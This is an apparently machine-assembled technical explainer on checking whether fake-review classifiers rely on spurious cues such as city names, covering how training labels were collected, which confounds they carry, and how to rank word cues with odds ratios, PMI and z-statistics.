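# Checking whether a fake-review classifier decides for the right reasons before it is deployed

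## What a fake-review classifier does and how it can be right for the wrong reason

A fake review is one written to pass as a customer's honest opinion. Researchers also call it deceptive opinion spam, to distinguish it from advertisements and off-topic posts, which readers spot easily. People are bad at recognising fake reviews. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) gave three student volunteers 160 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The best student judged 61.9% correctly and the worst 53.1%. A simple statistical model trained on the same collection reached nearly 90%.

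That model is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort reviews into fake and genuine. The students' scores show why a classifier would be useful to a website and why it is hard to check. A moderator who cannot tell a fake review from a genuine one learns little by rereading what the classifier flagged.

### From a review to a decision

A fake-review classifier takes a review and outputs a fraud score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that its designers interpret as the probability that the review is fake. A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the threshold is 0.9, the site blocks a review that scores 0.93 and publishes one that scores 0.85. The site can lower the threshold without changing the model, which catches more fakes but also blocks more honest customers. A person can also make the final decision. According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, the company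 runs every product review through machine-learning models before publication, and human investigators take over when a case needs more evidence.

The score can draw on three kinds of input. The first is the text, including its words, punctuation and length. The second is the author's behaviour, such as how often the account posts, how far its ratings differ from other people's, and when it signs in. The third is the links between accounts or reviews. *Let Relations Speak* (2026) connects two Yelp reviews if the same user wrote both, or if both concern the same business and appeared in the same month. *CRoC* (2025) describes Yelp data in which the linked items are reviews and Amazon data in which they are users. Links matter because fraudsters often work in groups. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes "co-bursting", in which several fake reviewers review the same products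 within a short period.

Four types of model cover most of the field.

A linear model on word counts gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the review. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained one on 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews and reached an F1 score of 0.88. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reviews that are fake, with recall, the share of fakes that the model flags.)

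Boosted trees suit behavioural signals, which come as a table of numbers. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account posted more than five reviews today, and training adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020) used a related method, the random forest, which grows its trees independently. In that study, a reviewer's deviation from other people's ratings was among the ten most important signals.

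A fine-tuned language model is a network trained first on a large body of general text and then on labelled reviews. In *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026) fine-tune a network called RoBERTa to estimate the probability that a review is spam. They pass that probability, with the text of similar past reviews, to a larger language model that makes the final decision.

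A prompted large language model gets instructions in place of training examples. One prompt in *Let Relations Speak* assigns the model the role of a fraud expert and requires a one-word answer, "fraud" or "normal". Qu and colleagues tested four commercial models on the Chicago reviews without giving them examples. Their F1 scores were low, from 0.30 to 0.59, mostly because the models mistook fake reviews for genuine ones. The weakest model caught only 19% of the fakes. These models were current in 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

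### Log-odds and the logistic function

Take an invented review: "We loved the Lakeview Chicago. Spotless room, kind staff, and the best pancakes in Chicago!" A linear model computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xⱼ is the number of times word j occurs, wⱼ is that word's weight, and b, the bias, is the starting value before the model has counted any words. The linear classifier of Ott and colleagues looks only at whether z is above or below zero. Logistic regression, the variety that Qu and colleagues used, goes further and treats z as the log-odds of fraud:

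z = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the probability that the review is fake, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.39; a probability of 0.5 means log-odds of zero. The logistic function runs the conversion the other way:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the bias is −1.0, "Chicago" has a weight of +0.9, "loved" +0.4 and "room" −0.3, and all other words have a weight of zero. "Chicago" occurs twice, so z = −1.0 + 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9, and p is 0.71. Removing both mentions of the city lowers z to −0.9 and p to 0.29, which changes the classification if the threshold is 0.5.

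A word's effect is better measured in log-odds than in probability. In a linear model, the two mentions of "Chicago" add 1.8 to the log-odds of any review, whatever else it contains. How much they change the probability depends on where the review started. Adding 1.8 raises a review from 0.29 to 0.71, but it raises a review already at 0.982 only to 0.997. The model gives the word the same weight in both reviews, but someone looking only at probabilities would conclude that it hardly matters in the second.

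Other models also yield log-odds. Boosted trees usually add up the outputs of their trees into a log-odds value. A fine-tuned network ends in one number per class, and the difference between the two numbers is the log-odds. With a prompted model, the operator can compare the probabilities of the two permitted answers if the supplier discloses them. Otherwise the operator has only the one-word answer.

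### Cues, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A cue is any property of a review or its author that a classifier can use. In the invented review, the word "Chicago", the exclamation mark and the length of fifteen words are all cues. If the same account posted nine five-star reviews of hotels in nine cities that afternoon, that is also a cue.

The burst of posting is an intended cue, meaning that the designers accept it as a reason to suspect fraud, though not as proof. Josh Meek, a data science manager at Amazon, gives the example of a product that gathers reviews quickly because its seller paid for advertising.

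The city name is different because "Chicago" could have a spurious correlation with the label, meaning a link that holds in the collected data but is not part of what the task is meant to measure. This would happen if the people who wrote the fake examples for the training data named the city more often than real guests did. If the trained model uses that link, as the invented model does with its weight of +0.9, the spurious correlation has become a shortcut.

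Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, put the first half of this formally. An attribute a has a spurious correlation with a label y if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

or in words, if knowing that a review has the attribute changes the probability of the label. Taken alone, the inequality is too generous, since it holds for every useful intended cue as well. Somebody who understands the task has to decide which of the correlated attributes are legitimate. Ravuru and Srivastava then separate the attributes that correlate with the label from the smaller set that the model relies on, and their results show why the separation is needed. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from the other. BERT exploited surface cues for contradiction that left RoBERTa unmoved. No table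 of word counts from the training data could have predicted that.

People can disagree about which cues are legitimate. The word "Chicago", for example, carries the highest weight towards "fake" in the best model of Ott and colleagues. Qu and colleagues argue that such words often appear because people who invent a stay tend to repeat the hotel's full name, including the city, as an advertisement would. If they are right, a designer might reasonably accept repetition of the hotel's name as an intended cue, but the word "Chicago" is still a poor proxy for it. When Qu and colleagues applied their Chicago word model to hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, its F1 score was 0.70, compared with 0.88 in Chicago, and in those cities the local city names were among the strongest signs of a fake.

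### Why held-out accuracy cannot expose a shortcut

Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct decisions on data that they kept out of training but collected in the same way. This check can reveal memorisation but not a shortcut, because the test data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data.

Suppose half the collected reviews are fake, and 60% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine reviews name the city. A classifier that flags every review naming the city, and no others, is correct on 60% of the fakes and 80% of the genuine reviews, so its accuracy is 70%. Its accuracy is also about 70% on a random test set from the same collection, because the proportions there are about the same. If a second classifier looks only at bursts of posting and also scores 70%, held-out accuracy does not distinguish the two. On a website where fraudsters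 and guests both name the city in 20% of their reviews, the first classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, no better than chance. The second keeps its 70% as long as fraudsters there still post in bursts.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network had no way to learn that it should use shape rather than position. It classified new pictures of the same kind very well, but did no better than chance once position no longer matched shape.

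Splitting the data more carefully does not necessarily help. Ott and colleagues always tested on hotels that were absent from training, which is stricter than a random split, but every hotel was in Chicago, so the city name could appear in both training and test reviews. Adding more data from the same source does not fix the problem either, because it contains the same correlation.

The clearest measured case comes from another text task. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, then collected 819 web pages on each subject to test it on new text. They also trained a second version after removing by hand many words unrelated to religion.

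| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Posts with irrelevant words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier relied partly on the word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts; 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class. The original scored higher than the cleaned version on held-out posts but lower on web pages, so anyone who chose between them on held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one. Shortcuts may not explain all of the original's 36.7-point fall, because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in other ways, and the cleaned version also lost 19.6 points.

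### Faithful and plausible explanations

If accuracy cannot expose a shortcut, the obvious next step is to look at the model's reasons. Many tools provide what look like reasons, for instance by highlighting the words that counted most. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities of explanations that are easily confused. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model really used, and plausible if it sounds sensible to a person. It can have either quality without the other.

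For the invented review, the explanation "flagged because it says Chicago twice" is faithful, and it sounds absurd enough to reveal the shortcut. "Flagged because the praise is vague and excessive" would hide the shortcut completely, because it sounds like a reason an experienced moderator would give. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people act on it. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

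Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether people approve of it, or even by whether it helps them make better decisions. Suppose a tool highlighted random content words whenever the model was right and random punctuation whenever it was wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words over the highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model works. Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible because any explanation simplifies, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

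This distinction matters for systems that write out their reasons. In Kostin and colleagues' design, the larger language model writes a short justification for each decision. It receives RoBERTa's probability and the text of similar reviews, but no record of which words produced that probability. Its justification may help a moderator, but it cannot reveal that RoBERTa reacted to a city name.

### Who pays for a shortcut

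A shortcut does harm in two directions. Honest reviewers who happen to show the cue get flagged, and fraud that lacks the cue passes.

Suppose a site runs the invented city-name classifier on 10,000 reviews, of which 1,000 are fake, the same one-in-ten proportion as in one of the test sets of Kostin and colleagues. The classifier flags 20% of the 9,000 honest reviews, or 1,800. If the fraudsters still name the city 60% of the time, it catches 600 fakes, so three of every four flagged reviews are honest. If they name it only as often as guests do, it catches 200 fakes and misses 800, while still flagging the same 1,800 honest reviews. Fraudsters who notice the pattern can easily cause this by leaving out the city's name.

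Behavioural cues can cause the same problem. Kamerer, in *Understanding the Yelp review filter*, compared reviews that Yelp displayed with reviews that its filter hid. Properties of the reviewer strongly predicted whether a review was hidden, while properties of the review itself had no relation to it. The filter was much more likely to hide reviews from occasional, isolated users. Some of those users may well have been frauds, but an honest customer who writes one review a year and knows nobody on the site fits the same description.

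### The order of the checks

The first checks cover how the fake and genuine examples came about and which cues go with each label. The next step is to list the words and signals that drive the model's decisions, and to ask whether such a list would reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Editing reviews then tests whether the score moves. Training examples, internal features and a language model's stated reasons offer further evidence. The remaining steps are to test the model on other writers, products and platforms, remove any shortcut, repeat the checks, and decide whether to deploy.

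## Where the labels come from and what else differs between the two classes

The first check, which needs no model, is for the designers to list the cues the classifier is meant to use, the cues that must not influence a decision, and the cues they cannot yet place in either group. They should do this before anyone looks at what the model has learned, because people easily find a reason for a cue once they know that it works. Qu and colleagues' explanation for "Chicago" is sensible, but it came 14 years after Ott and colleagues found the word at the top of their model's list of cues.

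For a hotel website, the list might begin like this:

| Cue | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many reviews from one account in a single day | Intended | Few guests have nine hotel stays to report at once |
| Nearly identical wording in several reviews by one account | Intended | Different stays give a guest different things to describe |
| Name of the city or hotel | Must not matter | Its frequency depends on which hotels the data collectors chose |
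| Length, punctuation and spelling | Must not matter | They vary with the website, the device and the writer's schooling |
| Pronouns and dialect | Must not matter | Their link with lying changes between cultures and tasks |
| New account, no photo, no friends on the site | Must not matter on its own | Many honest occasional customers fit the description |
| Few concrete details about the stay | Undecided | Some fraudsters know the product well |
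| Signs that a language model wrote the text | Undecided | Honest customers also use writing tools |

Pronoun use, for example, is an unstable cue to deception. Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues (2021), in *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension*, compared truthful and deceptive texts in eleven datasets from six countries and concluded that no uniform method will work across cultures and languages. English speakers tend to use fewer first-person pronouns when they lie, but Spanish and Romanian speakers often omit the pronoun whether or not they are lying. The pattern can reverse even within English. In the study by Ott and colleagues, fake reviewers used "I" more than real guests did, perhaps to stress that they had been there.

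Missing detail is harder to classify as a right or wrong reason. Psychology offers some support for accepting it as a cue, since people who remember an event tend to report more sensory and spatial detail than people who invent one, and the genuine hotel reviews did contain more of it. But some fraudulent reviewers have real experience with the product. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) describes campaigns on social media that recruit real reviewers to buy real products. A classifier that looks for missing detail would probably pass their reviews, and so would a rule that trusts every verified purchase.

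Once the list is written, the designers can audit the labels. For each class, they ask who wrote the texts, where, when, for what reward and with what knowledge of the product. They also ask who or what decided that a text was fake. Any answer that differs between the classes is a confound, because the model can learn that difference instead of learning to tell whether a review is honest.

### How Ott and colleagues collected 800 reviews

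Ott and colleagues paid people to write fake reviews so that they could be certain the reviews were fake. They posted 400 writing tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 20 tasks for each of the 20 Chicago-area hotels that had the most reviews on TripAdvisor. Only workers in the United States with an approval rating of at least 90% could take part, and each could write only one review.

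The researchers gave each worker the hotel's name and website. They asked the worker to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a fake customer review that sounded realistic and put the hotel in a good light. They paid one dollar for each accepted review and rejected texts that were plagiarised, unintelligible, about the wrong hotel or shorter than 150 characters.

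Collecting 400 acceptable fakes took about 14 days. Workers spent eight minutes on average, but 47 submitted in under a minute. The fastest submission arrived after five seconds and contained 114 words. The researchers suspected that these workers had started writing before they accepted the task, to get around its 30-minute limit.

For the genuine class, the researchers began with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They removed 3,130 that gave fewer than five stars, 41 that were not in English, 75 that were too short, and 1,607 by first-time reviewers, whose reviews they thought more likely to be spam. From the remaining 2,124, they selected 20 per hotel so that the distribution of lengths roughly matched that of the fakes. They had chosen popular hotels partly to keep hidden fakes out of the genuine class, since one more good review does little for a hotel that already has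 hundreds.

They then divided the 800 reviews into five parts, each containing every review of four hotels. They trained each model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been the test set. The best model was a linear classifier that used single words, word pairs and 80 psychological word categories from a text-analysis program called LIWC. It classified 89.8% of the reviews correctly, compared with 88.4% using single words alone and 76.8% using the LIWC categories alone.

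The three student judges, who had scored between 53% and 62%, strongly tended to believe the reviews, and one of them called fewer than 12% fake. They also hardly agreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.11, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

The most useful result for an audit comes from one of the weaker models, which scored 73.0% using only the proportions of nouns, verbs, pronouns and other parts of speech. Ott and colleagues attribute this to the difference between imaginative and informative writing, which fits the idea that people writing fake reviews invent details that real guests would remember. But the score could also reflect a difference in style between people who write to order for a dollar and people who post on a travel site for their own reasons.

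### What the collection controlled

| Property | Fake reviews | Genuine reviews | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 20 for each of 20 hotels | 20 for each of the same hotels | Yes |
| Length | 150 characters or more | Drawn to match the fakes | Yes |
| Opinion | Positive, by instruction | Five stars | Mostly |
| Writer | Paid workers in the United States | TripAdvisor members with earlier reviews | No |
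| Place of writing | A task on Mechanical Turk | TripAdvisor | No |
| Knowledge of the hotel | Its name and website | Presumably a stay | No |
| Motive | One dollar and the risk of rejection | The writer's own | No |
| Time of writing | One period of about two weeks | Whenever guests chose to post | No |

Without the first three controls, a classifier could have scored well by recognising a hotel, counting words or looking for praise. Splitting by hotel also prevented the model from scoring better by memorising facts about individual hotels. The split could not remove the other differences between the classes, because all five parts contained the same two kinds of writer.

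Removing first-time authors probably made the genuine label more reliable, but it also meant that the genuine reviews came from experienced reviewers, while the fake ones came from workers who wrote one review each. A model could learn to recognise signs of experience on TripAdvisor, and would then be likely to label genuine reviews by newcomers as fake.

Knowledge of the hotel is a special case because many fraudsters invent their stays. It is still a confound if the site also faces fraudsters who know the hotel, such as its employees.

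### An experiment that separated honesty from its companions

In *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) measured how much such differences inflate accuracy. They recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to write about smartphones. Owners reviewed the phones they had liked most and least. The researchers randomly assigned each owner to write honestly or to claim the opposite of their real opinion. Non-owners wrote one positive and one negative review of phones from brands they had never owned. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers and matched them to the participants' reviews by phone and rating, using substitutes where Amazon had too few.

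They could then train a classifier on pairs of classes that differed only in honesty, or in honesty and one or both confounds. Each comparison used equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover results from separate tests on positive and negative reviews.

| What differed between the classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty | 60.3–69.9% |
| Honesty and ownership of the phone | 66.2–74.2% |
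| Honesty and website of origin | 84.4–86.9% |
| Honesty, ownership and website of origin | 87.8–88.1% |

The last row has the same confounds as the Chicago collection, and its accuracy is close to the 89.8% that Ott and colleagues reported. When the two classes differed only in honesty, the classifier beat guessing by between 10 and 20 points, down from about 38. The two studies used different products and classifiers, so we can't use these results to calculate what the Chicago score would have been without the confounds, but it would probably have been much lower.

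Differences in where the reviews came from raised accuracy by more than 14 points, even though Soldner and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They removed every feature that never varied within one of the classes, to exclude phrases specific to a website, such as "verified purchased". This eliminated 94% of the single words and nearly all the word pairs, but the remaining features still carried enough information about a review's origin to raise accuracy.

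Designers still need to consider ownership, even though its effect is small. Soldner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some Mechanical Turk workers lied about products they knew and others invented reviews of products they did not know. A classifier could tell the invented reviews from truthful ones, though not very well, but it performed close to chance on the lies. Recruited buyers have the product, so they are more like the workers who lied about products they knew.

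### Labels from Yelp's filter

A website that already hides suspicious reviews can supply both classes, so they no longer differ in origin. Yelp shows its filtered reviews to anyone who follows a link at the bottom of a business's page. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) treated the filtered reviews as fake and the rest as genuine. It used 9,170 filtered and 55,025 unfiltered reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area.

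To reproduce the earlier conditions, they kept only the four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, 416 filtered and 3,090 unfiltered, and balanced the classes by sampling from the larger one. They then trained the same kind of linear classifier on the words. On the crowdsourced reviews their version scored 88.8%, which shows that they had rebuilt the method correctly. On Yelp's hotel reviews the best score was 67.6%. (The 88.8% comes from a model with single words and word pairs, and the 67.6% from single words alone. Adding word pairs lowered the Yelp score to 64.9%.)

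Mukherjee and colleagues considered two explanations: Yelp's labels might be very noisy, or the fakes in the two collections might use language differently. To investigate, they merged all the fake reviews in a collection into one long text and all the genuine ones into another, estimated how often each word occurs in each, and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(F‖N) = Σ F(w) · log₂( F(w) / N(w) )

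F(w) is the probability of word w in the fake text, N(w) is its probability in the genuine text, and the sum runs over all words. A word that makes up 0.4% of the fake text and 0.1% of the genuine text contributes 0.004 × log₂ 4, or 0.008, to the sum. The largest contributions come from words that are common in fakes and rare in genuine reviews. Swapping F and N gives KL(N‖F), which is large when genuine reviews contain many words that fakes rarely use.

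For the crowdsourced collection, the two values were almost equal, at 1.007 and 1.104, and each class had many words that were scarce in the other. For the comparable Yelp hotel reviews, KL(F‖N) was 2.061 and KL(N‖F) only 0.928. The 200 most influential words accounted for about 70% of that gap. On this evidence, people whose reviews were filtered wrote much like everyone else but overused a limited set of words, including "us", "price", "feel" and "nice". The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no words in common, was 0.274 for the crowdsourced reviews and 0.125 for Yelp's.

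Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the paid workers wrote poor fakes, perhaps because they knew little about the hotels and had little to gain. They thought Yelp's spammers tried to sound like real customers but overdid it. The confounds could explain the difference without assuming anything about the writers' skill or motives, because the two classes came from different sites and different kinds of writer in the crowdsourced collection but not on Yelp. The Yelp accuracy of 67.6% also falls within the range that Soldner and colleagues found when the classes differed only in honesty, although a filter that hid many honest reviews would also lower accuracy.

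The word probabilities for the crowdsourced collection also look partly wrong. The published table gives "we" a probability of about 0.00012 in the fakes. The 400 fakes contain roughly 46,000 words, so "we" should occur only five or six times in total. Yet one fake that Ott and colleagues print as an example uses the word five times. An error in processing the text probably exaggerated the divergence. The gap in classification accuracy does not depend on these figures, since the 88.8% agrees with the original result.

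Mukherjee and colleagues then trained classifiers on the crowdsourced fakes and tested them on Yelp reviews of the same 20 hotels and of others. The genuine training examples came first from TripAdvisor and then from Yelp. Accuracy stayed between 52.7% and 54.9%, and the models found only about a third of the filtered reviews. A model that had learned to recognise the writing of Mechanical Turk workers would fail this way, because the Yelp test data contained no known examples of their writing.

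### What the 86% measures

Reviewers' behaviour predicted Yelp's labels much better than their words did. Mukherjee and colleagues computed five features for each reviewer: the largest number of reviews in one day, the share of positive ratings, the average review length, the average distance from other people's ratings, and the greatest similarity between any two of the reviewer's texts. They report that 75% of reviewers with filtered reviews had posted six or more reviews in a single day, while 90% of the other reviewers had never posted more than three in a day. The five features alone predicted the labels with 83.2% accuracy for hotels and 82.8% for restaurants. Adding words and word pairs raised accuracy to 84.8% and 86.1%.

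The 86% for behavioural features measures how well a model reproduces the decisions of Yelp's filter, which supplied the labels, not how much fraud it detects. The filter's workings are secret, and it may use the same behaviours. If it hides reviews from accounts that post in bursts, then bursts will predict the label whether or not those accounts are fraudulent.

Mukherjee and colleagues addressed part of this problem by leaving out friends, usefulness votes and account activity, because filtering itself changes them. A hidden review attracts few votes, and a spammer who notices the filtering may abandon the account. But the remaining features may still have influenced the filter, which the researchers themselves thought likely. They also took the close link between abnormal behaviour and filtering as a sign that most of the labels were right. That inference is weak if the filter relies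 on abnormal behaviour, because the link would then appear even if the filter were often mistaken.

The language of the filtered reviews gives somewhat more independent support, because it differed from the language of other reviews in ways that psychologists associate with lying. But the difference was small, and a behavioural filter could produce it by selecting reviews from a different sort of customer.

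Kamerer studied the same filter in 2014, sampling Yelp reviews of restaurants on Chicago's north side and of religious organisations across the city. He added more filtered reviews because the first draw contained few. Reviewers whose restaurant reviews were visible had on average 112 friends on the site and had written 210 reviews, compared with seven friends and ten reviews for those whose reviews were filtered. A profile photo accompanied 93% of the visible reviews and 35% of the filtered ones. Reviews of religious organisations showed the same pattern, but tests of emotional and sensory vocabulary found no difference between visible and filtered reviews in either category.

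Some of these gaps may be effects of filtering, since people whose reviews nobody sees make few friends. But Yelp's explanation suggests that isolation also causes filtering. In a video for visitors, the company said it tries not to highlight possible fakes, unhelpful rants, or reviews by users it knows little about. A classifier trained to call all filtered reviews fake would therefore learn to treat having few friends as a sign that a review is fake.

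The two studies also differ on review length. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 92% of reviewers with no filtered reviews averaged more than 200 words per review. In Kamerer's samples, visible reviews averaged 144 words for restaurants and 150 for religious organisations. The samples were different and the filter may have changed, but the discrepancy matters because removing review length from the features reduced accuracy more than removing any other feature did. Designers who inherit such labels should rename them "filtered" and "not filtered", and find at least a small set of fakes that someone has confirmed by other means.

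A dataset can be confounded even when its fakes are confirmed. Soldner and colleagues describe a set of Amazon book reviews in which investigative journalists had identified the fakes. The genuine reviews were of books by famous authors such as Arthur Conan Doyle and Stephen King, on the assumption that nobody would bother to fake reviews of their books. A classifier trained on this set could learn to treat a famous author's name as a sign that a review is genuine.

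### Machine-generated fakes

A language model can generate thousands of fake reviews whose origin is certain. *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products* (2022) used GPT-2, an early language model, to imitate Amazon reviews. A classifier separated the imitations from the originals almost perfectly, and human raters did much worse. Later datasets gave similar results. In *AiGen-FoodReview*, Gambetti and Han (2024) reached 99.80% accuracy on 21,143 restaurant reviews with pictures, some authentic and some machine-generated.

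Gambetti and Han partly explain these high scores. They found that models using only measures of a text's readability and a picture's photographic qualities performed about as well as their large network. These measures capture patterns typical of the program that produced the text and picture, but contain no information about whether anyone ate the meal.

Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach tried to make the task harder in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (2026). They summarised genuine Google reviews from before 2018 and had six language models write 78,724 new reviews from the summaries, which kept the subject matter of the two classes similar. They varied the instructions with 50 prompts and 117 tones, and sometimes told the models to add spelling mistakes. A fine-tuned RoBERTa network still reached an F1 score of 99.98% on held-out data.

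The generated reviews had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones. On average, they also contained about 21 more punctuation marks and 42 more distinct words. Both counts rise with length, so part of the difference may come from the generated reviews being longer. Either way, a classifier could do well using cues excluded by the list at the start of this section.

Tests on other text suggest that the network had learned something narrow. Its F1 score fell to 30.4% on Reddit posts, 35.6% on news and 40.6% on film reviews from a separate collection of human and machine writing. But when Schäfer and colleagues kept the same prompt templates, the score stayed above 99% on reviews by three language models that were absent from training, even when the subject changed to health apps. They suspect that the prompts left traces in the text. Fake reviews written with a different prompt might not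 contain those traces.

A classifier may also work better on some kinds of review than on others, which an overall score doesn't show. Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024), in *MAiDE-up*, collected 10,000 genuine and 10,000 generated hotel reviews in ten languages and found that how well detection worked depended on the language, the hotel's location and whether the review was positive. A site that operates in several countries needs separate results for each country.

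People and language models not trained for the task do poorly at telling real reviews from generated ones. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) compared 25 real Amazon reviews with 25 generated ones. Schäfer and colleagues summarise an experiment that also used 25 of each, in which 288 participants judged 50.82% of the reviews correctly and seven language models performed close to chance. Trained detectors have an advantage over both groups because they can learn the patterns of one generator from thousands of labelled examples.

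That small comparison also shows how an audit can miss a confound. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* reports no significant difference in length between the classes (p = 0.156), even though the generated reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36. With only 25 reviews per class, a test can easily miss a large difference. Anyone who built a bigger dataset in the same way should measure length again.

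Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would misclassify some reviews, because an honest guest may ask a language model to tidy up a complaint and a fraudster may write every word by hand. Schäfer and colleagues therefore treat detecting generated text and detecting fake reviews as separate tasks. Salminen and Mustak likewise restrict a study to human-written fakes, arguing that these differ fundamentally from generated text in their language and psychology. *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*, however, reports that its classifier also worked on fakes written by people. A site should confirm this on its own fraudulent reviews before relying on it.

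Labels sometimes come from existing detection tools too, which creates the same circularity as Yelp's filter. *Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate* presents a set of Amazon reviews with authenticity scores from commercial tools. Researchers can use the set to compare a new detector with the old ones, but agreement between them does not show that the detector or the tools are right.

### Label sources and the shortcuts they invite

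| Source of the "fake" label | What the label records | Shortcut it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Paid writers, compared with reviews from a website | Who wrote the text, and where | The style of paid workers, or names taken from the task |
| Participants told to lie or be honest | Whether the writer followed an instruction to lie | Ignorance of the product, if only the liars lack it |
| A platform's filter | Whether the software hid the review | The filter's own rules, such as distrust of isolated users |
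| Fakes exposed by journalists | Whether an investigation covered the review | The products or authors that the investigation happened to cover |
| A language model | Whether a machine wrote the text | The generator's punctuation and vocabulary, or traces of the prompt |
| An existing detection tool | The tool's verdict | The tool's mistakes |

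## Searching the training data for cues tied to the label

The audit of the labels suggests how fake and genuine reviews might differ. The next check, which also needs no trained model, measures how much they differ on each cue. The auditor picks a property that a review either has or lacks, such as the word "Chicago", more than three exclamation marks or an account without a photo, and counts the fake and genuine reviews that have it.

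### One word in a two-by-two table

Suppose "Chicago" occurs in 240 of 400 fake reviews and 100 of 400 genuine ones. These counts are invented, because Ott and colleagues published the word's rank among their model's cues but not the number of reviews containing it. Anyone can get the real counts from the *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022), a public-domain dataset that contains their 800 reviews and 800 negative ones.

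| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Chicago | 240 | 100 | 340 |
| Does not | 160 | 300 | 460 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The cue's precision is the share of reviews containing the word that are fake, 240/340 or 0.71. Its coverage is the share of fake reviews that contain the word, 240/400 or 0.60. These are the precision and recall of a rule that flags every review naming the city.

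The odds ratio compares the two classes directly. The odds that a fake review names the city are 240 to 160, or 1.5, and the odds that a genuine one does are 100 to 300, or about 0.33:

odds ratio = (240 / 160) / (100 / 300) = 4.5

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the word is equally common in both classes. Unlike precision, the odds ratio doesn't depend on how many fakes the collectors chose to include. On a site where one review in ten is fake, and fake and genuine reviewers use the word at the same rates as in the training data, the word's precision drops to 0.21 while its odds ratio stays at 4.5. If the word were the only cue, logistic regression would give it a weight of 1.50, the natural logarithm of 4.5.

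Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the word and the class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log₂( P(word, class) / (P(word) · P(class)) )

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between "Chicago" and the fake class is log₂(0.30 / (0.425 × 0.5)), or 0.50. Zero would mean no link. PMI is convenient for ranking a long list of words, but it tends to rank rare words too high. If "pancakes" occurs in four reviews and all four are fake, its PMI is 1, twice that of "Chicago", even though four reviews are weak evidence.

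The z-statistic takes the amount of evidence into account. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, compute it for every word in a collection:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the word's precision, p₀ is the share of fakes in the whole collection, and n is the number of reviews that contain the word. For "Chicago", z = (0.706 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 340), or about 7.6, so the precision is about 7.6 standard errors above the 0.5 we would expect if the word were unrelated to the label. The table compares "Chicago" with two other words, again using invented counts.

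| Word | Fake | Genuine | Precision | Coverage | Odds ratio | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 240 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 7.6 |
| pancakes | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | Infinite | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| my | 320 | 240 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 3.4 |

Ranking these words by PMI would put "pancakes" first and "my" last, while ranking them by z-statistic would reverse the order. Gardner and colleagues found real examples of this in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The two words with the highest z-statistics for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which are so common that a PMI ranking would probably have missed them.

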